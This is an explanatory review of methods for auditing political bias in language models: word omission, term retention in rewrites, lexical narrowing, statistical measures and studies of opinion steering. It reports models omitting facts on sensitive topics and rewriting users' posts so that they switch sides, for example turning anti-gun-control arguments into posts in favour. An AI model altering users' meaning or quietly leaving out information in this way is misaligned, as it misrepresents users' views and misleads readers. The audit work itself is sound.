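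The researchers also listed words that V3 used and R1 left out entirely. The most common omissions included "transparency" for specific events, and "people", "government" and "leader" for broad issues. They concluded that DeepSeek suppresses language about transparency, accountability and civic mobilisation, and sometimes amplifies propaganda. Their evidence for amplification is that words such as "innovation" and "enhance" are among the 500 most frequent in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Many of a newspaper's most frequent words are common in any formal writing, so the claim would need a comparison with Chinese text that the party does not control.

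V3 is a separate model with its own tendencies, which makes the whole word list hard to interpret. The words R1 most often left out, on both types of topic, were "evaluation", "dimension", "objective" and "core". For specific events, "suggestion" and "improve" were also near the top. These look more like words from an essay review than forbidden political vocabulary. V3 received a long piece of reasoning as its prompt, so it may sometimes have commented on the reasoning instead of turning it into an answer. This is a guess, but the researchers could test it by listing the missing words for the 20 comparison topics. If "objective" and "dimension" are also missing from answers about the Nobel Prize, censorship is not the reason.

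The paper's measure of similarity between the two texts has a further problem. It uses TF-IDF, a method that multiplies a word's frequency in a text by a weight for how few of the texts contain it. The printed formula for that weight is

IDF = log(*N* ÷ (1 + number of texts containing the word))

where *N* is the number of texts, in this case two. A word found in only one text gets a weight of log(2/2), which is zero. A word found in both gets log(2/3), or about −0.41. The paper states that all TF-IDF values are non-negative, so the formula as printed cannot be the one used.

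The error matters because the printed formula ignores every word that appears in only one text, and those are the words the study was meant to find. It would give "police arrested tenants" and "police protected tenants" a similarity of 1, a perfect match. A common software version adds constants that keep every weight positive, and it would give about 0.50. The researchers may well have used a similar version, but anyone repeating the study would have to find out whether they did.

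### Short answers

Length is the easiest sign of an omission to check, since the auditor only has to count characters. In *There is No War in Ba Sing Se* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested 15 models with 1,118 sensitive questions and statements in 13 languages. They reached the online models through connections in 12 countries and collected more than 700,000 responses. The responses they classed as moderated had a median length of 398 characters, compared with 906 for the others. Moderated responses also arrived faster, and the researchers suggest that length and speed might help to detect moderation.

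Their figure combines refusals with what they call soft moderation, so one-sentence refusals could account for much of the difference. Soft moderation is also much broader than omission, because it includes false statements and ethical objections as well as partial answers and evasions. When a model disputed the claim that gay people are a burden on society, the researchers counted the reply as moderated, although it may have left out nothing the user had asked for. The measured rate of soft moderation also depended heavily on the classifier. Two general-purpose models labelled about 16 and 17 per cent of responses as soft moderation, while the researchers' own classifier labelled 54 per cent.

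Differences between languages and places also need careful interpretation. Soft moderation affected 14.3 per cent of responses in German and 24.9 per cent in Zulu, which might reflect how little Zulu text the models had learned from. Russia was the location with the highest overall moderation rate, at 33.0 per cent against an average of 29.8. But OpenAI's and Google's models were not available there, which left only DeepSeek, Grok 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Claude had the highest moderation rate of the models tested and GPT-4.1 the lowest, so the Russian figure may partly reflect which models were available there.

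Results from a single model avoid that problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated more than 50 per cent of its responses to political statements about Germany when the connection came from India, about 35 per cent when it came from Germany and about 29 per cent when it came from Brazil. However, the researchers chose up to half of the statements in each set at random, so the model may not have received the same statements from all three locations.

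Pan and Xu provide a better test of length because they recalculated it without refusals. Their figures also show how each model's answer length differs between two sets of questions. The table gives the average number of characters per answer on 30 less sensitive questions about China and on the full set of 145, which includes those 30. Where Pan and Xu tried several randomness settings, the table uses the lowest.

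| Model | 30 less sensitive questions | All 145 questions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 602 | 425 | 29% |
| Ernie Bot | 321 | 246 | 23% |
| BaiChuan | 422 | 337 | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 1,102 | 965 | 12% |
| GPT-4 | 413 | 382 | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 550 | 513 | 7% |
| ChatGLM | 457 | 447 | 2% |
| Llama 2 | 322 | 318 | 1% |
| Llama 2, uncensored | 331 | 328 | 1% |

DeepSeek's answers became much shorter when the questions were more sensitive, while GPT-4's hardly changed. On the full set, DeepSeek wrote longer answers than GPT-4, so comparing the two directly would hide this drop and suggest that DeepSeek leaves out less. The three models whose answers shortened most are all Chinese. ChatGLM, the only one of the four Chinese models that predates China's rules for generative AI, barely shortened its answers. A model might also write less about an imprisoned activist because it has less information,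 but the American models show that the harder questions alone need not shorten answers by a fifth or more.

An answer's length does not reveal what is missing, because an answer of any length can omit a relevant fact. When asked about internet censorship, one Chinese model said that the government manages the internet lawfully and keeps it clean, but never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

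### A list of facts

An auditor can instead write down in advance what a full answer should contain. Pan and Xu did a minimal version of this by specifying the key parts of a correct answer. A response about Gao Yu, for example, had to state that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. By this standard, about 22 per cent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with between 6 and 10 per cent for the American models. The test can detect an answer that lacks the key parts, but not one that mentions the arrest and leaves out the reason for it.

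*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* used much longer lists, with more than 1,500 facts for 90 questions about China. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times, split the answers into separate facts, kept those that appeared at least three times and had a different model check them. They could then mark each fact as mentioned, not mentioned or contradicted, which distinguishes omissions from false statements. For a question about how people in China remember the Tiananmen Square protests, the list includes candles and the image of the man who stood in front of the tanks.

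Because the facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, the list also lacks anything that model tends to leave out. The researchers also chose the questions on which the Chinese model Qwen3 had been least accurate, so the results cannot show how often it omits things in general. An auditor can avoid the first problem by taking the facts from people. For the question about rising rents, an auditor could collect options from tenants' unions, landlords' associations, legal aid offices and local newspapers.

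With such a list, the auditor could ask the question 100 times, with the same word limit each time. If mediation appeared in 95 answers and rent strikes in 3, the model would be able to mention rent strikes but would rarely do so. If rent strikes never appeared, the auditor could ask directly what a rent strike is, to check whether the model can explain the term. In the first case, pooling all 100 answers would count rent strikes as mentioned, which suits a study of what information can be drawn out of a model. But a tenant who asks once would have a 97 per cent chance of not hearing about them.

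The list does not show how often answers should mention rent strikes. For a baseline, an auditor could ask housing advisers the same question under the same word limit. If only 5 in 100 mentioned a rent strike, the model's 3 would be unremarkable. The auditor could also compare the model's answer with its answer to a mirrored question, such as what homeowners can do about rising property taxes. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for pairs such as socialism and capitalism. It warns that a model can score well for balance by being equally cautious on both sides, so it scores helpfulness separately. An assistant that never mentioned rent strikes to tenants or tax strikes to homeowners would look balanced, even though it had left out an option for both groups.

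## How can the loss of a political word in a rewrite be measured?

A rewrite is easier to audit than an answer to a question, because it can be compared with the user's draft. A term's retention rate is the share of drafts containing the term that still contain it after being rewritten.

No study appears to have measured how often rewrites keep contested terms such as "death tax" or "wage theft". The nearest precedent, Chen and Chen's *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026), measured the loss of rude and emotional language. It gave four small, freely downloadable models thousands of tweets, comments and other short texts with the request, "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning," and counted how often features of the originals disappeared. Llama-3.1-8B removed profanity from 82 per cent of the messages that contained it, and Qwen3-14B from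 26 per cent. Llama also removed intensifiers from 65 per cent of the messages that had them, but first-person pronouns from only 5 per cent. If models treat political words at all like swear words, how often rewrites keep them will depend heavily on the model.

### Drafts and instructions

The audit should use real drafts from opposing sides, such as leaflets, petitions and letters to newspapers. They should be free of AI editing, because an assistant may already have removed the words in question. Recent texts carry that risk. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) tracked punctuation in congressional press releases from 2021 to 2025 and found that their style changed measurably and quickly. That doesn't prove that a model wrote any particular release, but an auditor can avoid the doubt by using texts from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. However, older texts lack the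 newest slogans, and a model may have seen famous texts in training. A few hundred new drafts that people write without AI assistance would help with both problems.

Each draft should go to the assistant several times, with instructions that permit progressively more change: correct the grammar, make it clearer, make the tone more professional. A loss under the grammar instruction is the hardest to excuse. In Chen and Chen's tests, a grammar-only request changed just 3 to 6 per cent of the tokens. When they asked for a polish that preserved the writer's exact tone, one model complied, mainly by changing almost nothing, and another ignored the request. *Almost AI, Almost Human* (2025) used finer grades of permitted change, including prompts that specified exactly how many words to edit. An auditor could use such a limit to see which words an assistant changes first. If it may change only five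 words of a flyer and "stealing" is usually one of them, the loss is hard to attribute to general rewriting.

Searching the rewrite for the original term is not enough. In an example from Abdulhai and colleagues, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" of self-driving cars, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but still concluded that America was not ready. A search for "not ready" would count the phrase as retained, even though the edit had reversed the reason for it.

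### What takes the word's place

The auditor should also record what happened to each term. The table gives constructed outcomes for a leaflet that says, "Repeal the death tax."

| Outcome | Text after the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Kept | "Repeal the death tax." |
| Kept at a distance | "Repeal the so-called death tax." |
| Replaced by the other side's term | "Repeal the estate tax." |
| Replaced by something vaguer | "Reform the taxation of inherited wealth." |
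| Dropped | A leaflet that no longer mentions the tax |
| Refused | No leaflet |

A simple search would count the first two outcomes as retention, though "so-called" tells readers to distrust the phrase.

Some terms will be dropped because the whole text got shorter. *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) asked models to improve argumentative texts and compared the results on 57 measures. The models shortened student essays by about 5 to 37 per cent on average, but lengthened very short arguments by about 40 per cent. Llama 3.1 shortened texts mostly by merging sentences. In the first drafts of one set of essays, it made an average of 5.5 merges per text and deleted only 0.3 sentences. It also used more words of four to six syllables and fewer short ones, which would tend to remove blunt words like "theft".

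An auditor can distinguish general shortening from selective removal by comparing the contested term with ordinary words of similar length and frequency in the same drafts. Shortening is a sufficient explanation if the rewrites keep 70 per cent of those words and 68 per cent of the mentions of "death tax", but not if they keep only 30 per cent of the mentions. It would be a weaker explanation for a flyer, since flyers resemble the very short texts that got longer.

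Paraphrase can also remove words without any preference for mild ones. Chen and Chen controlled for this by translating each message into German and back. They measured how well a classifier, a program trained to sort or score texts, could still rank messages by hostility. Back-translation changed 21 per cent of the tokens and preserved 92 per cent of this ability, while Llama's polishing changed 36 per cent and preserved 42 per cent. Llama changed more tokens, which makes the gap look larger than it is. On average, each additional tenth of the tokens changed lowered the preserved ability by 9.7 points, so a 21 per cent change would normally lower it by about 20 points. Back-translation lowered it by 8, less than half the expected loss.

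Back-translation may be a poor control for political terms, however. The usual German name for such a tax is *Erbschaftsteuer*, or "inheritance tax", so a program that translates "death tax" into German and back might return "inheritance tax" even though it has no bias toward polite English.

### Human editors as the comparison

A human-edit baseline shows how human editors change the same texts when given the same instruction as the model. Abdulhai and colleagues built something close to this from 86 student essays written in 2021. Each student had revised their essay after an expert commented on it, and the researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three models. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models changed the essays more than the students had and moved them in a shared direction, whereas the students' revisions moved them in different directions. The students' revisions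 predate ChatGPT, so it cannot have influenced them. However, students revising their own essays know what they meant, unlike an editor working on a stranger's flyer.

Wikipedia's edit history allows a model's edits to be compared with human ones word by word. Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, asked GPT-4 to neutralise passages that Wikipedia's editors had already corrected for bias. GPT-4 removed 79 per cent of the words that the editors had removed, but it also made many other changes. The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it deleted. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the result shows why an auditor also has to count the changes that only the model made, including additions. Someone who checked only the words that the editors cut would conclude that the model edited much as they did.

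The count is still needed when readers approve of a rewrite, because they can like a version that loses the author's words. In the same study, 70 per cent of ratings by online workers favoured GPT-4's versions as more neutral and 61 per cent as more fluent.

Choosing suitable human editors to compare the assistant with matters as much as having a comparison at all. Wikipedia's editors remove loaded words because the encyclopedia's policy requires neutrality, so an assistant that removed "stealing" from a flyer would look normal compared with them. For campaign material, an auditor should recruit people from both sides who edit such material, and not tell them which words are under study.

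### A worked example

Suppose an auditor has 200 drafts containing term A, which one side uses, and 200 containing term B, the other side's counterpart. When it rewrites the drafts, the assistant keeps A in 120 and B in 170.

| | Assistant's retention | Human editors' retention | Loss beyond the editors' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Term B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Gap (B − A) | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

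The 95 per cent interval for the assistant's gap is

(*r*B − *r*A) ± 1.96 × √[*r*A(1 − *r*A)/*n*A + *r*B(1 − *r*B)/*n*B]

where *r* is a retention rate and *n* is the number of drafts. This gives 0.25 ± 0.08, or about 0.17 to 0.33, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Editors also drop A slightly more often than B, and subtracting their gap of 0.02 leaves 0.23.

That last figure is less certain, because the editors' rates are estimates too. If the editors worked on 200 drafts of each kind, and we treat the four rates as independent, the interval is about 0.13 to 0.33. With only 50 of each, it widens to about 0.09 to 0.37. Human editing is the expensive part of the audit, so an auditor will be tempted to have fewer drafts edited.

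Rewriting the same draft many times doesn't replace collecting more drafts. If the 200 texts for each term were 20 drafts rewritten ten times each, and the draft entirely determined whether the assistant kept the word, the auditor would have only 20 independent observations per term. The interval for the assistant's gap would then run from about −0.02 to 0.52.

An audit also needs a rule for counting refusals. Llama-3.1-8B declined to rewrite 7.5 per cent of the messages in Chen and Chen's toxicity test, nearly all of them at the hostile end. The main analysis excluded those messages. When the researchers counted each refusal as the message delivered, the surviving ability to rank hostility fell from 42 to 31 per cent. An auditor should report retention both with and without refusals. In the example, if 20 of the 80 texts that lost term A were refusals, retention would be 0.60 with them and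 0.67 without them.

A lost word would matter less if users put it back. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) indirectly tested whether they do, with 1,501 British adults. Each gave opinions on three political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from the person's rating, notes or own paragraph, and the person could edit it until it reflected their view. People edited only 23 per cent of the paragraphs, mostly lightly. If users in the example edited at the same rate, and every edit restored the missing term, A's retention would rise only from 0.60 to about 0.69. Campaigners probably care more about wording than survey participants do, so the true figure could be higher.

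### Fewer words for the same thing

A gap of zero would not rule out narrowing, because A and B could both fall to 0.60. To measure narrowing separately, an auditor can list all the terms people use for one thing and calculate the effective number of terms:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*, and effective number = exp(*H*)

Here *p* is each term's share of all mentions, and *H* is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly the shares are spread. The effective number of terms is 4 when four terms are equally common, and it falls to 1 if one term accounts for all mentions.

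Suppose workers' drafts use four terms for wages that an employer has failed to pay:

| Term | Share in drafts | Share in rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Wage theft | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Stolen wages | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Unpaid wages | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Payroll errors | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| **Effective number** | **3.6** | **1.7** |

All four terms survive in the rewrites, so a count of distinct terms would show no change. The effective number shows that the rewrites have less than half the variety of the originals, but it does not show who benefits. It would be the same if "stolen wages" had taken the 0.85 share and "unpaid wages" the 0.01, although that result would be less favorable to employers. The auditor must also count any new term that the assistant introduces, such as "compensation discrepancies", or the shares will be wrong.

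Existing evidence of narrowing is mostly about style. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts written before ChatGPT's release. They report that rewriting reduced the variance in writing complexity across texts by 21 to 50 per cent, but the effect varied with the model and the instruction. Llama 3 halved the variance of the stories when asked to rephrase them, but increased that of the abstracts by about 23 per cent when asked to correct their syntax and grammar.

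The researchers also found that 87 per cent of the rewrites' similarity scores were above 0.95 out of 1, and concluded that rewriting preserved the core content. Huber and Niklaus concluded that their models preserved meaning, based partly on sentiment and on how the parts of an argument fit together. Such measures are poorly suited to detecting changes in contested terms. "Death tax" and "estate tax" refer to the same tax, so swapping one for the other in a long text would barely change a similarity score.

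Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to identify an author's party using 710 texts from a congressional collection. The average score fell from 0.66 on the original texts to 0.59 on the rewrites, where 1 is perfect and the random baseline was 0.49. The classifiers mislabelled Republicans as Democrats more often than the reverse. Some of the words that mark a party must therefore have become less informative, but the result doesn't show which ones.

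In a further test on categories of words, the link between party and anxiety-related words was no longer statistically significant after rewriting, while the link between party and adverbs remained. A very small change can be enough for a link to be lost. For example, in the study, the link between pronouns and extraversion counts as lost because the correlation fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which took it below the threshold for significance.

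Another reason for caution about classifiers is that one trained on original texts may do badly on rewrites simply because they look unfamiliar. When Chen and Chen retrained theirs on polished messages, it recovered 39 per cent of its lost ability to rank messages by hostility. It did not recover the rest because polishing had made different messages nearly identical.

The same distinction applies to political words. If an assistant always changed "stealing" to "misusing" and changed no other word to "misusing", readers who knew its habits could work out the original, but they couldn't if it changed "stealing", "wasting" and "neglecting" all to "concerns". The record of replacements would reveal which was happening, since it shows how many different words were replaced by the same one.

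### Finding lost words that nobody listed

A list of contested terms, like a list of topics, can reveal only the losses its author expected. An auditor can avoid this by comparing every word in the drafts with every word in the rewrites, but the simplest comparisons give misleading results. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, showed this with speeches about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. When they subtracted one party's word proportions from the other's, the most Democratic word was "to" and the most Republican was "the". Ratios favoured rare words. The odds of a Republican saying "April" were 7.4 times a Democrat's, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants.

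Common words produce large differences in proportions by chance, and rare words produce large ratios by chance. The remedy is to calculate a log-odds ratio with a prior and divide it by its own uncertainty. The prior is a set of imaginary observations, added to both groups, which pulls each word towards no difference until the real counts outweigh it. Applied to drafts (1) and rewrites (2), the formulas are

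δ = ln[(*y*₁ + *a*) / (*n*₁ + *A* − *y*₁ − *a*)] − ln[(*y*₂ + *a*) / (*n*₂ + *A* − *y*₂ − *a*)]

variance ≈ 1/(*y*₁ + *a*) + 1/(*y*₂ + *a*)

*z* = δ / √variance

where *y* is the number of times the word occurs, *n* is the total number of words, *a* is the word's imaginary count and *A* is the sum of all the imaginary counts.

In this constructed example, the drafts total 100,000 words, and so do the rewrites. The prior adds 10,000 imaginary words to each set, divided among the vocabulary in proportion to how often each word appears in the two sets combined.

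| Word | In drafts | In rewrites | Difference | δ | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6,000 | 5,800 | 200 | 0.03 | 1.9 |
| stealing | 60 | 12 | 48 | 1.41 | 5.0 |
| mountebank | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3.04 | 1.2 |

The top-ranked word is "the" by the plain difference and "mountebank" by the log-odds ratio. Only *z* picks out "stealing", which is much rarer in the rewrites and common enough for the change to be convincing. In the Senate speeches, using a prior based on all topics removed "the" and "of" from the 20 most Republican words and added "infant" and "brutal".

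The method is better at suggesting which words may have been lost than at proving a loss. It treats every occurrence as independent, so one speech that repeats "stealing" thirty times counts as thirty pieces of evidence. And if an auditor tests 10,000 words against the usual threshold of 1.96, about 500 will pass by chance even if nothing has changed. The auditor should therefore take the highest-ranked words and measure their retention rates in a fresh set of drafts.

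### False differences from rare words

An auditor may also want to know whether rewriting makes two political camps sound more alike. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, developed a suitable measure for speeches in Congress. It is the probability that a listener who starts with no idea of a speaker's party would, on average, assign to the correct party after hearing one phrase. If Republicans choose a phrase with probability *q*R and Democrats with probability *q*D, the listener's belief that its speaker is a Republican is

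ρ = *q*R / (*q*R + *q*D)

and partisanship, summed over all phrases, is

π = ½ Σ *q*R ρ + ½ Σ *q*D (1 − ρ)

A value of 0.5 means that phrases reveal nothing about party, and 1 means that the parties have no phrases in common.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, and using observed frequencies instead exaggerates the difference. Suppose two camps choose at random from the same 1,000 phrases, all equally likely, so the true value is 0.5. If an auditor collects 1,000 phrase uses from each camp, most phrases will occur only a few times or not at all, and many will occur in just one camp by chance. The formula will then give about 0.72. With 100,000 uses from each camp, it will give about 0.50.

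Before this error was corrected, party language in Congress appeared no more distinct in recent years than in the past. After the correction, the chance of correctly guessing a speaker's party from a one-minute speech rose from 57 per cent in 1989–90 to 73 per cent in 2007–09.

The simpler correction leaves each speaker out when judging that speaker's phrases. If one tenant writes "mountebank", that tenant's leaflet can't serve as evidence that "mountebank" is a tenants' word. The method ignores phrases that only one person uses. It leaves a small bias and can't adjust for other differences between the camps, such as region. Gentzkow and colleagues therefore preferred a second method, which adjusts for such differences and applies a penalty that shrinks a phrase's party difference towards zero unless the data strongly support a difference. They checked both methods by assigning speakers to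 parties at random, which should give a result of about 0.5.

An auditor could calculate π for the drafts and then for the rewrites, leaving out all of an author's texts at once. A fall in π would suggest that the camps had become harder to tell apart. Without the correction, the comparison could err in either direction. Shorter rewrites contain fewer phrases, which adds false differences between the camps, but a model that relies on stock phrases leaves fewer rare ones, which removes false differences.

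### Who chooses the terms?

Statistical methods can reduce bias in the choice of terms to audit. In Senate speeches on taxes, Monroe and colleagues' methods identified "death tax" and "marriage penalty" as Republican language without anyone naming them in advance. Gentzkow and colleagues found that the growing difference between the parties' speech came more from the words they used on a topic than from their choice of topics, so word choice is worth auditing even when an assistant allows every topic.

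A word list drawn from the Senate reflects senators' vocabulary and may contain nothing about rent strikes. A reasonable procedure is to use statistics to find candidate terms in both sides' texts, have people from each side add and remove some, and finalize the list before the assistant rewrites anything. The auditor should publish the rejected terms too.

The list should include common words as well as slogans. Many text studies discard very common words, but Monroe and colleagues point out that this would remove "her", which matters in speeches about abortion. Lists also go out of date. In debates on defence, "Iraq" became a Republican word after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and moved towards the Democrats as the war went badly.

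Mirrored pairs are hard to find because the two phrases often differ in more than their politics. "Death tax" is a campaign slogan, while "estate tax" is the tax's official name, so an editor who simply prefers official names will remove the first and keep the second. Gentzkow and colleagues give a less balanced pair. After a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando in 2016, Democrats called the attack a "mass shooting" and Republicans called it an act of "radical Islamic terrorism". The first phrase describes what happened, while the second also asserts a motive and names a religion. An assistant might question the second for lack of evidence, or because of a rule about religion, without favouring either party.

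Comparing the assistant's rewrites with human edits removes part of this problem. Suppose editors from both sides keep "death tax" in 70 per cent of drafts and "estate tax" in 95 per cent. If the assistant's rewrites show the same 25-point gap, it treats the two terms no more unequally than the editors do, though the editors' habit may be unfair to the campaigners.

A cleaner test keeps the word the same and changes who uses it. Both the tenants' and the homeowners' flyers accuse the mayor of "stealing our homes", so if the assistant keeps "stealing" more often in one than in the other, the word itself can't be the reason. Some terms can't be tested this way. The nearest counterpart to "rent strike" is probably "tax strike", but the two differ legally. The auditor can then only compare how the assistant and human editors treat "rent strike", and report the loss without claiming that the other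 side was treated better.

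## Do rewrites push political writing towards neutrality or towards one side?

An assistant can keep every contested word in a flyer and still change what the flyer argues, so an auditor also has to read the whole text. A "neutral" text could be one that takes no side, takes a side only weakly, or sounds calm. If an assistant changed "The mayor is stealing our homes" in the tenants' flyer to "We firmly believe that the mayor's housing policy must change", the flyer would sound calmer but be just as opposed to the mayor. Studies of rewriting disagree about neutrality partly because they have measured different things.

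### Essays that take no side

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of those 55, 28 generated less than 40 per cent of their text with it, if any, and 27 relied on it heavily. The researchers then used GPT-4o to classify which side, if any, each essay took. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among the heavy users than among those who wrote alone.

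The 69 per cent figure is a relative increase, not the share of essays that became neutral. A rise from 20 to 34 per cent or from 40 to 68 per cent would produce about the same figure. The evidence is also fairly thin, with only 27 heavy users. The paper gives the probability of such a gap arising by chance as 0.017 in one place and below 0.036 in another.

The larger problem is that the researchers assigned access to the assistant, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People with no firm view on money and happiness may have been more likely to use it heavily. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would help to show whether this explains the neutral essays or whether the assistant caused them. If the assistant made essays neutral, the group with access would have a larger share of neutral essays overall. If undecided people were just more likely to use it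 heavily, the two groups would have similar shares, and light users would have written fewer neutral essays than usual.

The question was not political either, and "up to a point" is a sensible answer to it. Most people who write a flyer about their rent have already made up their minds on the issue. The result applies best to someone who asks an assistant for an essay without giving an opinion, as a student might before a class debate.

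The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the people who wrote alone did, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. Writers' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an assistant has preserved what they wanted to say.

### The same paper's evidence against neutrality

Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and model revisions of 86 student essays on self-driving cars. Their study avoids the problem of choice because the researchers decided what the models would edit. They gave GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku five kinds of instruction, from fixing the grammar to expanding the essay. The models moved the essays in the same direction even when told to correct only grammar. The researchers describe that direction as support for self-driving cars, which is one side of the debate, but their evidence for this is mostly a handful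 of examples.

The models received expert comments on each essay's claims and evidence. The researchers report that supplying these comments reduced the shared drift, so the comments don't seem to excuse the larger changes.

When the models made general revisions to the essays, words with positive associations became 37 to 54 per cent more common and words with negative associations 24 to 38 per cent more common, so the vocabulary did not become calmer. The prose did become less personal. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent. A tenant who begins a letter with "I have lived here for thirty years" needs that pronoun because she is offering her own life as evidence.

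### Surer and less angry

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* measured how AI assistance changes readers' impressions of writers. 1,501 British writers approved paragraphs produced by AI models, and 10,017 other people then rated these and the writers' own paragraphs without knowing that a model had been involved. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their opinions, 7.8 points more confident, 3.7 points less angry and 9.6 points more optimistic.

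The AI-assisted paragraphs were less neutral in position and milder in mood than the human ones. They were also more alike, varying less on 22 of the 29 characteristics that readers judged, partly because the models changed weak writing more than strong writing. For example, apparent confidence rose by about 18 points for writers who had seemed unconfident and by about 3 for those who had already seemed confident.

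The results probably differ from those for the essays about money because the models received different input. In the British study, every model received the writer's rating, notes or full paragraph, which indicated which side to argue. An assistant given only a question has no such indication and may present both sides. The changes were also smaller when writers supplied more of their own text. Across the 20 characteristics rated from 0 to 100, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model saw only a rating of agreement, and about 5 or 6 when it saw a full paragraph.

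Huber and Niklaus concluded that Llama 3.1 made argumentative texts more neutral in tone, but average sentiment fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per cent, on a scale where 100 per cent is fully positive. Sentiment is also a poor guide to position, because writers can call for the same rent strike in a cheerful leaflet or a furious one.

### Thirteen topics

None of these studies can show whether rewriting favours particular causes. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, using eight freely downloadable models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which together came from five model families. The models improved tweets on six topics and turned single-sentence arguments into posts on eight. There were 13 topics in all because abortion appeared in both sets.

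The researchers made ordinary requests, such as "Improve the following post" and "Make the following post more engaging", and gave the models a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning. For each text, they tried three wordings of the request and collected five responses to each.

To score the opinion in a text, the researchers trained five classifiers for each topic. Each classifier converted the text into a list of numbers and compared it with the average for human texts labelled "in favour" and the average for those labelled "against". The weighted result was a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Together, the classifiers correctly identified the side of about 87 per cent of the tweets and 90 per cent of the arguments. The score measures the classifiers' confidence, so a post can move from 0.70 to 0.97 because its position became easier to recognise, even if that position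 is no stronger.

The bias of an edit is the new score minus the old one. The researchers report that Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, had a statistically significant bias on all six topics covered by tweets. It moved posts in favour of feminism, abortion, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. Other models mostly showed similar patterns.

A bias in favour of both Clinton and Trump doesn't look partisan. It could come from a tendency to make any post more positive about its subject, since a tweet that mocks a politician is negative and making a post "more engaging" often means making it more upbeat. The rewrites that changed sides show a more political pattern.

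### Posts that changed sides

The main analysis leaves out rewrites that the classifiers placed on the opposite side from the original, because Tsirtsis and colleagues reasoned that users would be unlikely to share a post that contradicted their own view. They report these reversals separately, and the table gives the percentage of rewrites that switched sides for two of the nine models. The figures for gun control and the death penalty come from the arguments, and the rest come from the tweets.

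| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, for to against | Gemma 3 12B, against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna, for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4 | 60.8 | 0.9 | 18.8 |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4 | 56.7 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Gun control | 0.2 | 31.6 | 0.6 | 20.8 |
| Abortion | 1.7 | 16.6 | 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7 | 11.7 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Donald Trump | 7.9 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
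| Atheism | 19.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Death penalty | 21.8 | 0.3 | 11.2 | 1.6 |

Most of the large asymmetries favour positions more common on the American left. A general tendency to make posts positive cannot explain the results for the death penalty, where the reversed posts ended up opposing it, or the difference between Clinton and Trump. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma, but it still turned about one in five arguments against gun control into posts in favour of it.

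Leaving out the reversals makes the main result a cautious estimate of bias. It removes the worst failures, including three-fifths of Gemma's rewrites of anti-feminist tweets. When the researchers put the reversals back, they found the same overall pattern of bias.

Some reversals look like misunderstandings. One tweet read, "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING", followed by a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral, a small French model, missed the sarcasm and produced an earnest warning about thinning Arctic ice. Other reversals are harder to excuse. Llama 3.1 8B received a tweet with the hashtag "AbortionIsMurder" and returned one with the hashtag "ProChoice". Sarcasm may be more common on one side of some topics. If so, a model that only misses sarcasm would still harm that side more.

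The study did not compare Gemma's rewrites with human edits. A person who agreed to make a stranger's tweet more engaging might also strengthen its stance, or remove an insult and lose the point with it. Human editors would surely reverse the stance of fewer posts than Gemma did, but we don't know how much of the milder drift they would also introduce. The tweets also date from 2016, and a model may handle today's arguments differently.

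### What a model says and how it edits

A company could only partly predict these biases by asking a model for its own views. The researchers had five of the models write statements on each topic and compared the average opinion in the statements with the average bias in the edits. The correlation was 0.41, where 1 would be a perfect match, so one measure accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation in the other.

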